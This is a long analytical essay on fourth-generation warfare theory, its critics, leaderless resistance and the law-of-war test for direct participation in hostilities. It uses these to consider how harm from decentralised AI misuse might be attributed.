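# Fourth-generation warfare, the line between combatants and civilians, and attributing harm from decentralised AI misuse

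## What fourth-generation warfare says about soldiers, civilians and politics

Fourth-generation warfare is the theory that the most important wars now set a state against a dispersed network rather than another state's army, and that the network tries to break a society's will more than to beat its army. The network is often made up of non-state actors (people or groups that are not organs of any state). *The Changing Face of War* (Lind, Nightengale and colleagues, 1989) proposed the idea in the *Marine Corps Gazette*, a professional journal. William Lind was a civilian who had pressed the US Marines to adopt manoeuvre tactics, and his four co-authors were Army and Marine officers. Thomas Hammes, a Marine colonel, later developed the theory into a general account of modern insurgency.

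Soldiers in a fourth-generation war face opponents who wear no uniform and disappear into the population. People who misuse AI systems can be just as hard to identify. Decentralised AI misuse means harmful use of AI systems by many individuals or small groups with little or no common command. Anyone who tries to stop or punish it soon has to ask, as in irregular war, who did it, what their legal status is, and whether anyone else is responsible. Lind and Hammes put the blurred line between combatants and civilians at the centre of their theory, which makes it a natural point of comparison. The theory has never been widely accepted, and Hammes (2007) conceded that most military thinkers still dismissed it even after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

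### Three generations and a guess at the fourth

In the 1989 scheme, first-generation armies of the modern era fought with smoothbore muskets in lines and columns. The second generation arose mainly from new technology. Rifles, machine guns, barbed wire and artillery firing from out of sight made lines and columns obsolete, so armies massed firepower instead of men. The third generation arose mainly from the ideas of the Germans, who knew during the First World War that they could not outproduce their enemies. By 1918 their infantry was bypassing strongpoints to collapse the defence from behind, and the later addition of tanks turned this method into blitzkrieg.

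Seventy years on, Lind and colleagues asked what would come next. They said that they meant to pose a question and that their partial answers might prove "false leads". They extended four trends that had grown from one generation to the next. Armies had spread out, so the next battlefield might take in the enemy's whole society. Very small groups might fight across it, each knowing what its commander wanted and working out for itself how to achieve it. Such groups would rely less on central supply and would live off the land and the enemy. Manoeuvre would count for more and mass for less, because a large force is an easy target. The goal would be to make the enemy collapse from within, for example by weakening the population's support for the war.

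The paper then sketches two possible futures, one of them driven by technology. In that future, robotics, remotely piloted vehicles and artificial intelligence might make radically different tactics possible, and a few soldiers might have the effect of a brigade. Computer viruses and logic bombs (hidden code that does its damage later) would disrupt civilian as well as military operations. The artificial intelligence in this passage is preprogrammed military equipment, used by picked soldiers in small units under a commander, so the passage does not foresee anything like a member of the public with access to a powerful general-purpose system.

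In the other future that "The Changing Face of War" describes, ideas drive the change, and the paper takes terrorism as its starting point. It denies that terrorism is itself the fourth generation, and notes that terrorism is old and had so far proved largely ineffective. But terrorists already worked on broad orders, lived off the enemy, and bypassed the enemy's army to strike at civilians. They also did this cheaply. The United States was paying $500 million for each stealth bomber, while the terrorist's equivalent was a car with a bomb in the boot that looked like every other car. The paper then asks what would happen if someone combined terrorism and high technology with three more things: a base in an ideology or religion instead of a nation, a direct attack on the enemy's culture, and skilled psychological warfare, especially through television news.

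Five years later, Lind, Schmitt and Wilson (1994) were much less tentative. In *Fourth Generation Warfare*, they settled on the idea-driven version and centred it on the state's loss of its monopoly on war. They took their historical argument from the military historian Martin van Creveld, who held that the familiar arrangement of war is recent and unusual. In that arrangement, a government decides on war, an army fights it, and the people support both while remaining distinct from both. For most of history, clans, tribes, cities, religious orders and trading companies also made war, and often every man strong enough to carry a weapon was a warrior. Lind, Schmitt and Wilson expected a return to something like that. They reasoned that people are loyal to whoever protects them, so when a state can no longer protect its people, their loyalty moves to a clan, a sect or some other body that can.

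The rest of the 1994 article is a polemic. It casts Islam as the West's most immediate challenger, treats Muslim immigration into Europe as an advance, and describes multiculturalism in the United States as the abandonment of Western culture. It offers little argument for most of this. But it also calls migration a form of war and an entire people a possible military instrument, which bears on the line between combatants and civilians. By that definition, a family that crosses a border to find work is part of an attack, even if nobody in the family has harmed anyone or means to. The definition removes the category of civilian altogether, which is a different problem from civilians being hard to tell from fighters.

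### Four distinctions that are said to fade

Lind and colleagues wrote in 1989 that "the distinction between 'civilian' and 'military' may disappear." That sentence contains at least three claims with different consequences.

The authors expected fourth-generation attackers to aim more at the civilian sector than at the military one, so that soldiers would speak of "targeted" and "untargeted" instead of "front" and "rear". If they were right, civilians would suffer more, but being targeted would not make them soldiers, just as bombing a city does not make its inhabitants soldiers.

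In CounterPunch's *The Four Generations of Modern War*, Lind began his account with the Peace of Westphalia in 1648, after which, he argued, states held a monopoly on war. Most of the visible differences between "military" and "civilian", such as uniforms, salutes and careful gradations of rank, date from the orderly battlefields of the next two centuries. Terrorists and guerrillas use none of them. Van Creveld (2000), in *Through a Glass, Darkly*, traced the military consequences back to the Second World War, when German forces in occupied Europe faced small groups who wore no uniforms, avoided open battle and blended into the surrounding population. Such guerrillas are still fighters, but their enemy cannot tell them from civilians. The tanks and bombers that had beaten the armies of great powers were almost useless against them. Light infantry, police and, above all, intelligence mattered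 instead.

The claim about helpers comes mostly from Hammes, who wrote in *Insurgency*, a 2005 paper for the US National Defense University, that the term "noncombatant" suits wars between states much better than it suits fourth-generation war. He was referring to crowds, protesters, people who give interviews and people who run websites, all of whom can put an army in an awkward position without using weapons. Yet in the same passage he described these people as legally noncombatants. So one of the theory's main proponents thought that the legal line remained, but that people on the protected side of it had become important to the fighting.

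Hammes's best example, the first intifada, suggests that the line between combatants and civilians mattered a great deal. In this Palestinian uprising, which began in the late 1980s, the leadership chose to limit violence and to confront Israeli troops with teenagers who carried rocks. Hammes (2005), in *War Evolves into the Fourth Generation*, cited figures from the Israeli group B'Tselem of 80 Israeli and 1,019 Palestinian civilian deaths. Television pictures of boys in T-shirts facing tanks changed how foreigners saw Israel and, in Hammes's view, how Israelis voted. The tactic depended on viewers caring about the difference between a teenager and a soldier.

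Lind and colleagues also expected the distinction between war and peace to be "blurred to the vanishing point". The American experience in Iraq shows how this can happen. President George W. Bush declared an end to major combat on 1 May 2003, but American casualties in the months of insurgency that followed far exceeded those of the invasion. At the end of June, the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, still denied that there was a guerrilla war. Hammes recounted that General John Abizaid, the new commander for the region, did not say until July that his troops faced a classical guerrilla-type campaign. For more than ten weeks, the people with the best information available could not agree on what kind of conflict they were in or whether it had ended. The length of such wars adds to the confusion. Hammes counted 28 years of fighting for the Chinese Communists and 30 for the Vietnamese.

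The two accounts differ in how closely they tie war to politics. The 1989 paper predicted that choosing targets would become a political and cultural decision as well as a military one. Hammes saw fourth-generation warfare as essentially political, and described its history as a series of steps away from the battlefield. Mao Zedong put political mobilisation first and guerrilla war second, but still planned to finish with a conventional offensive. Ho Chi Minh took the political fight to his enemies' home countries, aiming to wear down French and then American willingness to continue. The Sandinistas, the left-wing movement that took power in Nicaragua in 1979, did without the final offensive. They built a coalition of businessmen, students and the urban poor, formed ties with American churches, and arranged visits for congressional aides. These efforts deprived the government of outside support,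 and it fell.

Hammes saw those churches and aides as having become part of the insurgents' network. They were also citizens lobbying their own legislature about foreign policy. Both descriptions can be true, because belonging to a network in this sense only means being useful to it. A churchgoer could belong to it without knowing whom she was helping, intending any harm or doing anything wrong.

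Hammes added a distinction between fighters and criminals, though by 2007 he thought it was often impossible to tell them apart. He saw some groups committing crimes to pay for their cause, and criminal groups adopting a cause to dignify their crimes. He placed the Central American gang MS-13 between the two, since it began as a criminal movement and had come to exercise political control over scattered neighbourhoods. He thought the Irish Republican Army had moved the other way and drifted towards crime. Van Creveld explained such drift by pointing out that members of terrorist organisations have to make a living, so the organisations turn to smuggling drugs and trading arms.

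### Networks, motives and the missing address

In the chapter of his 2004 book *The Sling and the Stone* that NPR published, Hammes defined fourth-generation warfare as the use of all available political, economic, social and military networks to convince the enemy's decision makers that their goals are out of reach or not worth what it would take to achieve them. He called it "an evolved form of insurgency". Its aim is narrower than in the 1989 picture, because it seeks to change the minds of particular people who can end a war. Its means are much wider, because only one of the four kinds of network is military. A bank, a charity or a television station can carry the message as well as a bomb can, and bombings are often meant to attract television coverage.

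Hammes also thought that the structure of insurgencies had changed. The Chinese and Vietnamese insurgencies were hierarchies, like the armies and businesses of their day. The insurgents in Iraq formed what he called a coalition of the willing. As he understood it in early 2005, the coalition included loyalists of the old regime, Sunni secularists, disgruntled soldiers, criminals, Sunni and Shia religious extremists, elements of al-Qaeda, and people seeking private revenge. Their one shared goal was to get the Americans out. Several regarded each other as enemies, and he expected them to fight among themselves once the Americans had gone.

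In the first months of the insurgency, American forces found no evidence of central direction, yet the bombings hit, one after another, the groups on which the occupation most depended: the police, the United Nations, aid organisations, coalition partners, Kurdish parties and Shia clerics. Hammes proposed that the insurgents were learning from news coverage of each attack, copying the ones that worked and dropping the ones that failed. The result had many of the marks of a self-organising network. He was not certain of this explanation, and elsewhere he mentioned signs of a command structure. But if he was right, attacks can fit a single pattern even when the attackers never communicated, so anyone assigning blame cannot treat the pattern alone as proof that someone gave an order.

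Hammes looked at why an armed group had formed to predict how it would fight and what limits it would respect. He borrowed three motives from a United Nations manual for people who negotiate with armed groups. Reactionary groups, such as the Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka and the Badr militia in Iraq, form when a community feels threatened and the state does not protect it. They mostly use conventional weapons and seldom trouble anyone outside their own area. Opportunistic groups, such as MS-13, want money or power and take advantage of a vacuum in authority. Ideological groups want to further a belief, and he thought them the most dangerous because they accept no limits and inventively turn a society's own assets into weapons. His examples were al-Qaeda, the Aryan Brotherhood and Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995. Hammes also added a hybrid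 type, and he said that most armed groups now pay for their operations through crime, so few fit only one type.

He also argued that nobody can deter the ideological groups, because their cause gives them a moral justification, and sometimes a duty, to use any weapon they can get. They also have "no return address", so they need not fear massive retaliation. He asked where the United States would fire its nuclear weapons in reply if al-Qaeda set one off on American soil.

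Hammes stipulates that al-Qaeda carried out the attack in his example, so the attacker is known, although the phrase suggests anonymity. The difficulty is that al-Qaeda has no territory or population of its own that the victim could threaten beforehand or strike afterwards, and better detective work would not change that. The argument also covers only one kind of deterrence, the threat of massive retaliation. It leaves open whether some members, or the people who supply and shelter them, would fear prison or the loss of their money. Hammes's own account of hybrid groups weakens the argument further. He observed that an ideological group which finds itself ruling an area must then protect the people who live there, and gave the Mahdi Army in Iraq as an example. Such a group has a territory and a population that an enemy can threaten.

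### The proposed fifth generation

Since each generation of war had put more power in fewer hands, Hammes asked where the trend would end. The fighters had changed from national armies to small groups of like-minded people with no formal organisation who choose to fight. People were shifting their allegiance from nations to causes, and the internet made it easier to find those who would go to extremes. A handful of people could already move world markets. In 2006 about twenty Nigerians raided an offshore Shell platform and took hostages, the company halted its output in the Niger Delta, and the price of oil jumped worldwide. Hammes used such trends to forecast a fifth generation of war, in which "super-empowered individuals or small groups" would use new technology to do damage that once took the resources of a state. He suggested that the anthrax letters of 2001 might be the first case,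 though two years before making that suggestion he had thought it much too soon to tell.

Most of Hammes's evidence came from biotechnology. The price of made-to-order DNA was falling fast, researchers had assembled a working virus from commercially available materials, and a science writer who had not been in a biology laboratory since high school had made yeast glow with some guidance. Hammes acknowledged that yeast is not smallpox. The examples show that the tools were spreading, but they provide much less evidence about whether a lone amateur could develop and use a weapon.

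He did not resolve a tension between the two generations. By his definition, fourth-generation fighters send a message to decision makers and need them to understand it, yet he described the anthrax attack as the work of someone with an unknown cause. An attacker who makes no demand and belongs to no visible movement can frighten a legislature and cost it a great deal of money, but cannot easily persuade it that a particular policy is not worth the losses. Very small groups may therefore fall outside the theory of political war and have more in common with ordinary criminals than with Mao. This matters for AI misuse because many of the people involved may have no political aim.

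### What "attribution" covers

When people complain that irregular violence is hard to attribute, they can mean any of four things.

They may mean that nobody knows who acted. That is a question of fact, and answering it requires identification, which means finding the machine, the account and the person behind an act. Or they may mean that they know who the person is but not that person's status. A combatant, in the strict sense, is a member of a party's armed forces in a war between states, who may lawfully fight and whom the enemy may lawfully attack. A civilian is protected from attack except while taking a direct part in the fighting. Identification cannot settle a person's status, because a name and a photograph do not show whether someone is a soldier, an insurgent, a gangster or a bystander.

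Or they may be asking who else answers for the act. International lawyers use "attribution" narrowly, to mean treating an act as the act of a state, and "legal attribution" is a clearer term for this. Other members of a group, and those who supplied the means, may also have to answer for it. Legal responsibility for helping, enabling or failing to prevent someone else's wrong is called secondary liability. Finally, they may be asking what response is allowed (arrest, prosecution, sanctions or armed force) and against whom.

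Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. In the summer of 2006, it was well known that Hezbollah was firing rockets into Israel. Hammes wrote that Iran had considerable influence over the group and had given it extensive support, but that Americans did not think Iran had instigated the war. Whether Iran was responsible for the rockets was therefore still an open question, even though there was no doubt about who had fired them.

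Lind and colleagues had described the same problem in 1989, using the drug trade as a preview of the fourth generation. The traffickers lived in a country whose government shielded them but could not control them, and American forces could not attack them without violating a friendly state's sovereignty. Lind and colleagues saw a related problem with terrorists at home. If a state keeps to its own laws, terrorists receive many legal protections. If it simply shoots them, the evening news may present them as victims. If it suspends its legal protections to deal with them, it gives them another kind of victory. In both cases, the difficulty was finding a response that the law and the public would accept, rather than identifying a suspect.

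## Whether the theory is sound, and whether such networks really lack leaders

Critics of fourth-generation warfare generally accept that small, dispersed groups can wear down a powerful state, but they dispute that this is new and that a sequence of generations explains it. The fullest attack came from Antulio Echevarria, a historian and director of research at the US Army War College's Strategic Studies Institute. In *Fourth-Generation War and Other Myths* (2005), he urged soldiers to abandon the theory. In his view, scholars already understood insurgency well, and the only real change was that globalisation had made it easier for armed groups to move people, weapons and ideas.

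Much of the debate that followed was about history, but some of it bears directly on attribution. If armed networks usually depend on states or have hidden leaders, an investigator who assumes they have no state backing or leaders will stop looking too soon.

### An old kind of war in a new sequence

Echevarria pointed out that insurgency goes back to classical antiquity, so it is far older than the second and third generations it supposedly followed. The Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz lectured on guerrilla war to junior officers in Berlin in 1810 and 1811, using the revolt in the Vendée in western France and the Spanish rising against Napoleon. Irregular fighters prolonged the Franco-Prussian War of 1870–71 by several months. T. E. Lawrence, who helped lead the Arab revolt in the First World War, thought guerrilla warfare was one-third military and two-thirds political. These wars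 all took place when, on the theory's own timetable, massed men and then massed firepower dominated war.

Echevarria also did not accept that an attack on the enemy's will sets the fourth generation apart. The Germans attacked at Verdun in 1916 to convince France that its losses would outweigh anything it could gain from the war, which is close to Hammes's definition of fourth-generation warfare. Khan (2010), in *A Response to Fourth Generation Warfare*, added the Savannah campaign of 1864, in which Union troops destroyed property and cotton plantations to break the American South's will to fight. Regular state armies carried out both campaigns.

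The word "generation" also suggests that each form of war replaces the one before it. Echevarria objected that forms of war mostly develop side by side, and that firepower mattered at least as much as manoeuvre in the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam. Khan found the supposed generations mixed together as early as the seventeenth century, when the Swedish king Gustavus Adolphus combined mobile field artillery with aggressive cavalry.

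The theory's supporters had an answer to the complaint that the old forms of war never went away. Defense and the National Interest, a website that published many of them, stated in *4GW Articles* that fourth-generation war would exist alongside second- and third-generation conflict. In a later column for traditionalRIGHT, Lind described each new way of war as usually mixed with elements of the old one, and told his critics that they could call the results "bananas" if they preferred. This resolves the complaint, but if every form is available at once, and the fourth is older than the second, the generation numbers are of very little use for predicting what an enemy will do.

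Echevarria also objected that massed manpower, firepower and manoeuvre are techniques, whereas insurgency is a whole form of war that can use any of them. The replies strengthened this objection. John Sayen, a military historian and retired Marine reserve officer, tried to rebut Echevarria in *4GW*, but explained that the second generation was about technology, the third about tactics and doctrine, and the fourth about "who fights and why". On that account, the first three generations are defined by one thing and the fourth by another. Who fights may well have changed, but the history of muskets, artillery and tanks is no evidence of it.

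Echevarria overreached when he argued that the next logical generation would be small, high-technology forces linked by computer networks. Lind replied in *The Ugly* that the theory came from observation, not deduction, and he was right that three past changes do not dictate a fourth. But that also means the first three generations are not evidence for the fourth. In a comment on Hammes's work, the strategist Lawrence Freedman offered a simpler view, treating fourth-generation warfare as a separate line of development consisting of strategies that weak groups have long used against stronger ones.

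### The treaty and the trinity

Echevarria disputed Lind and van Creveld's claim that the state's monopoly on war dates from the Peace of Westphalia, which ended the Thirty Years' War in 1648. He pointed out that the treaty gave some 300 princes of the Holy Roman Empire sovereignty over their territories, including the right to declare war and make alliances. They could not ally against the emperor or the Empire, and a prince who changed his religion would forfeit his lands. These principalities were not nation-states, and the treaty did not reserve war to states of any kind. Van Creveld himself had admitted that cities, religious leagues, independent noblemen and robbers went on fighting. Echevarria thought cost explained the later dominance of states better than law did, because few others could afford an army.

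Sayen still insisted that the treaty had in essence given states the sole right to wage lawful war, but Echevarria's evidence on this point is much better. Sayen also argued, without relying on the treaty, that states crushed their armed rivals over the following centuries, though in much of the world they did not finish until the late nineteenth century, and that those rivals are now coming back. He readily agreed that non-state war is old, but he thought states' inability to suppress it was new.

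In *Reexamining Fourth Generation War as a Paradigm for Future War* (2014), Brian Tinklepaugh, a US Army major, tested three propositions from Lind's later writing: that the state faces a universal crisis of legitimacy, that wars within states have become more frequent and intense as a result, and that wars between states are obsolete. He compared each with research in political science and concluded that the patterns of war after 1945 largely continued those of the previous three centuries. He also held that a single contrary example would refute the theory, which is too strict a test for a claim about a trend rather than a universal law. His finding of continuity does not depend on that test, and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 has made it even harder to call war between states obsolete.

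The argument over Clausewitz was partly about terminology. Van Creveld called the new conflicts "nontrinitarian" because they lacked the usual division between a government that decides, an army that fights and a people that supports them. *Elegant Irrelevance* (1993), an early critique of the theory, identified this idea as the theory's central tenet. Echevarria objected that Clausewitz's trinity consists of three forces: hostility, chance, and the attempt to use war for a purpose. Clausewitz matched these forces to the people, the army and the government, but he knew that such institutions take many forms, and a clan or tribe can supply the purpose as well as a cabinet can. Echevarria concluded that no war can be nontrinitarian, because all three forces appear in every war.

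Lind called this "bait-and-switch on a grand scale". He said that Clausewitz has several trinities, and that the one made up of army, government and people runs through the whole book. Sayen added that van Creveld was only pointing to a relationship that people in Clausewitz's day took for granted, not trying to restate Clausewitz.

Echevarria showed that van Creveld had chosen a bad name, but he did not refute van Creveld's observation that it matters whether the government, army and people are separate. That observation remains useful, whatever Clausewitz meant. If the men of a clan decide on a raid together, carry it out and go back to their farms, an outsider cannot tell fighters from other people by asking which institution they belong to.

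### Which theory the critics attacked

Lind, Sayen and Gary Wilson, a co-author of the 1989 article, complained that Echevarria had criticised the wrong version of the theory. Echevarria took his opening definition, "evolved insurgency", from Hammes, who had not helped to write that article. Lind thought Hammes was wrong to equate the fourth generation with insurgency, although The American Conservative's *Two Intifadas and a Flawed Theory* recommended Hammes's book to anyone interested in the subject. Sayen went further and said the definition would make the term "fourth-generation warfare" meaningless, because insurgency already has a long history.

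Wilson wrote in *DoD defends itself against dangerous new ideas about 4GW* that critics attack things Lind and his colleagues "did not say or hold out as incontrovertible". The 1989 text gives him some support, since they said in it that they were posing a question and denied that terrorism was itself the fourth generation. Echevarria was also unfair to them in places. He accused them of imagining terrorists with futuristic weapons instead of improvised ones, yet their article compared the stealth bomber with a car bomb. He also offered the Second World War and the Cold War as proof that American forces could operate outside a framework of nation-states, but Lind could easily answer that the alliances in those conflicts were made up of states.

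But the complaint about the target is only partly true. Echevarria dealt separately with the theory as it stood in 1989, in the mid-1990s and after 2001, and his chapters on Westphalia and Clausewitz concern van Creveld and Lind far more than Hammes. The defence that the authors had only asked a question also applies only to the 1989 article. Echevarria noted that after the 11 September 2001 attacks a leading proponent announced "Fourth-Generation Warfare's First Blow". Wilson himself quoted, with approval, a retired colonel who thought that most of the authors' predictions had come true, so critics may also hold the authors to the predictions that failed.

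Part of the trouble was that the supporters had never agreed on a definition, so critics could hardly avoid misdescribing the theory. *Is 4GW Dead?*, a collection of commentary on the blog Zenpundit, traces a split to the late 1990s between Lind and van Creveld, who stressed the decline of the state, and Hammes, who stressed techniques that even states could use against each other. *4GW Articles* contains both versions. It classifies a group's attempt to take over a particular state as ordinary insurgency, not fourth-generation war, yet the same page gives the Sandinistas, who took over Nicaragua, as an example of fourth-generation war in its most developed form.

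### The states behind the networks

Echevarria's most useful criticism for attribution was that states were central on both sides of the conflict, and it drew the least direct reply. He wrote that a number of states supplied terrorist groups with money, weapons and safe havens, although it is tempting to see the groups as self-sufficient. Other states cut off the groups' funds, restricted their movements and arrested their leaders.

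Khan applied this argument to the wars that the theory's supporters most often cite as victories of the weak. The Vietnamese communists relied on enormous material support from the Soviet Union and China, and the Afghan fighters who drove out the Soviet army received advanced weapons from the United States. The communist insurgents in Malaya lost, and the authorities there could easily cut them off from outside help. Three cases cannot show how much foreign support matters in general, and Khan did not separate its effect from those of other differences between the wars. They do show that an account of Vietnam or Afghanistan is seriously incomplete if it mentions only the insurgents' political skill.

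Lind replied that Echevarria had ignored the central point, the state's crisis of legitimacy. Even if that crisis is real, we still need to find out who pays for the weapons, because people who lose faith in their own government may take up arms with another government's money. Whether that government is legally responsible for what they do is a separate question, which no one can consider without first looking for the funding.

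Echevarria's account of Hamas and Hezbollah also does not fully fit the idea of a network with no fixed base. Both groups ran clinics, schools, sports clubs and welfare programmes, and both became political parties. These activities helped them to recruit and to maintain safe houses, but also gave each group offices, officials and a public that it could not simply abandon.

### Resistance without a leader

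If armed networks have no leaders, nobody above the attacker can answer for an attack. The best-known argument for building a movement this way came from Louis Beam, an American white supremacist and Ku Klux Klan member, who wrote it in 1983 and republished it in 1992. In *Leaderless Resistance*, Beam (1992) credited the idea to Ulius Louis Amoss, an intelligence officer who had proposed it in 1962 as a way to resist a communist takeover of the United States. *'Leaderless Resistance'*, a history of the concept, finds a version earlier than Beam's in the National Socialist Liberation Front, an American neo-Nazi group of the early 1970s.

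Beam reasoned by elimination. In a pyramid, where orders pass down from a leader, one informer can expose everyone below and often some of those above. Separate cells limit the damage, but the communist cells he had in mind needed a headquarters and outside funding, and his movement had neither. That left individuals and tiny groups who would report to no one. He expected them to act alike because they shared a philosophy and followed the same news through leaflets, newspapers and computers. Some would decide for themselves when to act, and others would follow whoever acted first.

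Beam called the method "a child of necessity", and his essay is better evidence of what he wanted than of how his followers behaved. The method also depends more on leaders than the essay's title suggests, since someone has to write the leaflets and choose their content, and Beam still valued open groups as places to indoctrinate newcomers. His historical model, the committees of correspondence of the American Revolution, is a poor precedent for cells that never communicate, because the committees passed information from colony to colony.

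*Extremism in America* (1999), a profile of Beam by the ADL, which monitors antisemitism, describes the cells as held together by ideology instead of formal organisation. Shared ideology leaves different evidence from a chain of command. A pamphlet that two strangers both read may explain why they chose similar targets, but it does not show that its author knew of either plan. A movement that wants to shield its leaders from prosecution also has good reason to say that it has none, so investigators cannot take that claim at face value.

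Scholars have debated whether Timothy McVeigh's 1995 bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City was an example of leaderless resistance or an attempt to set off a mass uprising. McVeigh had no known commander, so he may have acted without a leader, but an accomplice, Terry Nichols, helped him prepare the bomb.

### Al-Qaeda's headquarters and its volunteers

The same issue divided two prominent terrorism researchers in 2008. Marc Sageman, a psychiatrist and former CIA officer, argued in his book *Leaderless Jihad* that a centrally organised campaign was giving way to a dispersed movement. He said small groups of loosely associated radicals in Western countries were forming and planning attacks on their own. Sageman had based an earlier book on the biographies of 172 terrorists, and by 2008 he had collected more than 500.

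Bruce Hoffman, a historian of terrorism, attacked the book in *Foreign Affairs*. He argued that al-Qaeda's central organisation was still active and could both direct plots from above and draw on local initiative. He relied partly on a National Intelligence Estimate, in which US intelligence agencies jointly concluded that al-Qaeda had protected or rebuilt its top leadership, its operational lieutenants and a safe haven in the tribal areas of Pakistan.

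Hoffman had written that Sageman believed al-Qaeda no longer existed as an organisation or carried out operations, and that local groups were the entire threat to the United States. In his published reply, Sageman denied holding either view and accused Hoffman of inventing a position for him. Without those claims, the two men were much closer than the exchange suggests, since a headquarters can organise some attacks while volunteers organise others. They still disagreed about how many attacks were of each kind and which kind was becoming more common.

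If Hoffman was right, the police should expect to find people who had trained in organised programmes, mostly abroad, and should track travel and recruiters. If Sageman was right, that search would miss groups of friends who had never left home.

Sageman's large collection of cases was better evidence than a single plot, but it could not settle the matter alone. Biographies show who a person's friends were and how he came to join them. They are weaker evidence of secret instructions, because a competent organisation tries to leave no record of them. The intelligence estimate showed that al-Qaeda still had leaders and a place to work from, but not that those leaders had ordered any particular attack. Tucker (2010), in *Jihad Dramatically Transformed?*, also questioned Sageman's claim that the internet was transforming how terrorists dealt with one another.

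### Attackers who act alone

Even a lone attacker, seemingly the clearest case of a network with no centre, can have ties to a wider movement. Beam expected his method to lead to very small cells, some with only one member, but that member was still supposed to share a movement's philosophy and follow its news, and might first have spent time in one of its open groups.

So an attacker can be "lone" in carrying out an attack without having lived in isolation. It would be a mistake, though, to treat every contact as an accomplice. A sister who hears a threat and does not believe it, for example, has not ordered the attack or supplied a weapon.

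None of these disputes undermines the observation that some armed groups fight in small units with little supervision, rely more on a shared cause than on a chain of command, and learn by copying one another. Such groups existed before 1648 and exist now, sometimes with a state's help. The observation does not depend on dividing warfare into generations, and it is not evidence that any particular group works this way.

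To find out whether an organisation directed an attack, investigators have to ask who trained the attacker, who paid, who supplied the weapon, and who knew the target in advance. Secret organisations hide their contacts, so a lack of evidence in the first week means little until investigators have searched phones, bank records and travel. The answers may also differ within one movement, or even within one plot, since an organisation may train someone who then chooses the target alone.

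## How the law of war tells fighters from civilians when nobody wears a uniform

An investigator who knows who trained, paid and armed an attacker may still not know whether an army could lawfully have shot him. In wartime, that depends on the principle of distinction, which requires each side to distinguish combatants from civilians and military objects from civilian ones, and to aim only at combatants and military objects. States wrote the principle into Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The principle is also customary law, so it binds states that never joined the protocol, including the United States, Israel and Iran.

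Crimes of War's *Art 51* quotes the key rule, Article 51(3) of the protocol, which protects civilians from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". The rule works without uniforms because it depends on what a person is doing. A civilian who joins in the fighting remains a civilian. The enemy may attack her during the act, but her protection returns afterwards.

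No treaty defines what a "direct part" in hostilities is. Between 2003 and 2008 the International Committee of the Red Cross, the humanitarian organisation that promotes the Geneva Conventions, held five meetings on the question, each with 40 to 50 legal experts. Its legal adviser Nils Melzer then wrote up the organisation's answer in *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (2009). The ten recommendations in it are still the usual starting point, although they are not binding and the experts disagreed about several of them.

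### Who has stopped being a civilian

In a war between states, nearly everyone outside the armed forces is a civilian. The one long-standing exception is for inhabitants who spontaneously take up arms against an approaching invader and carry them openly. A militia that fights for a state with that state's agreement belongs to its armed forces, even if the members hide their weapons and dress as civilians. Melzer thought it would be illogical to give fighters the greater protection of civilians because they had failed to distinguish themselves from civilians. They may still lose prisoner-of-war status and a soldier's immunity from prosecution because of their disguise.

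Fighters are harder to identify in wars against non-state groups, which seldom keep membership lists. Melzer's solution was to count as members only those with a "continuous combat function", meaning a lasting role that involves taking a direct part in the fighting. Family ties and sympathy do not make someone a member. Recruiters, trainers, financiers, propagandists and arms smugglers remain civilians, even if they work for the group full time, unless they also fight. So do the protesters and website owners whom Hammes saw as important to modern insurgencies. The 1994 idea that a whole people can be a military instrument conflicts with this test.

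### Three tests for a single act

A civilian's act has to pass three tests before it costs her protection.

The act must be likely to do enough harm. Any harm to the enemy's military operations is enough, even without violence, so tapping a headquarters' telephones, clearing mines or interfering with a military computer network can all qualify. An act that does no military harm must be likely to kill, injure or destroy. Sniping at civilians therefore qualifies, but cutting off a town's electricity or tampering with its computer networks does not unless it has a military effect. Either may still be a serious crime.

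The act must also cause the harm directly. Melzer took this to mean that it must cause the harm in one causal step, or be an integral part of a specific military operation that does. A civilian who drives ammunition to a firing position at the front takes a direct part in hostilities, but one who drives it from the factory to a port does not. The enemy may still bomb the truck on its way to the port, but has to weigh the driver's probable death against the military gain. Distance doesn't matter, so someone who steers a drone from another continent is as directly involved as a rifleman. Nor does it matter whether the person's contribution was indispensable. An army cannot fight without food and shells, yet the people who produce them keep their protection, while one of several lookouts at an ambush loses his even if the others could have managed without him.

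Finally, the act must be linked to the conflict, meaning it must be designed to help one side by harming the other. Civilians who block a road to help insurgents escape meet this test, but refugees who block a road that an army needs do not, nor do bank robbers who shoot at police during a war. The test depends on the act's evident purpose, because a soldier with seconds to decide cannot know what someone is thinking. As a result, even children and people forced to fight can lose their protection from attack. Melzer made an exception for people who are completely unaware of their role, such as a driver who does not know that his cargo contains a remote-controlled bomb.

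If soldiers doubt whether a person is protected from attack, they must presume that the person is. The certainty they need to set aside that presumption is lower than in a criminal trial, and depends on the information they have, how urgent the situation is and how much harm a mistake would cause.

An act that passes the tests is not necessarily a war crime, and losing protection is not a punishment. But civilians do not have combatants' immunity from prosecution for lawful acts of war. If a farmer killed one of an army's soldiers last week and has gone back to his fields, the army may not shoot him unless he threatens someone again. It may arrest him, and a court may try him for murder.

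### The revolving door and the wider readings

Soldiers dislike that result because the farmer can fight every night and be legally protected from attack every morning, while the soldiers he fights are lawful targets even when asleep. Lawyers call this the "revolving door", and Melzer's experts disagreed about it.

Melzer replied that the law deliberately lets civilians regain protection each time they stop fighting. This protects people who pose no military threat at the time, and troops who see a man in a field cannot reliably tell how often he has fought or whether he will again. Melzer did not extend this rule to members of organised armed groups, who he said are no longer civilians and may be attacked for as long as they keep their combat role. He feared that if they too could regain protection between attacks, opposing armies would lose faith in the law and begin to ignore it.

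Oddly, under this compromise, the less organised a movement is, the more protection its fighters keep between attacks. In an armed conflict, a member of one of Louis Beam's leaderless cells would be better protected between attacks than a guerrilla with a commander, even if both had carried out the same number of attacks.

Israel's High Court of Justice dealt with repeat attackers differently in its 2006 ruling on the army's policy of targeted killings. The court classed members of independent Palestinian armed groups as civilians. But it held that someone who has made a terrorist organisation his "home", and who commits a chain of attacks with short rests between them, loses protection for the whole chain because each rest is preparation for the next attack. Melzer's approach would often allow an attack on the same man, because it would no longer class him as a civilian. But Melzer would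 not let an army add up the separate acts of a civilian who belongs to no armed group, because he thought this would lead to attacks on the wrong people.

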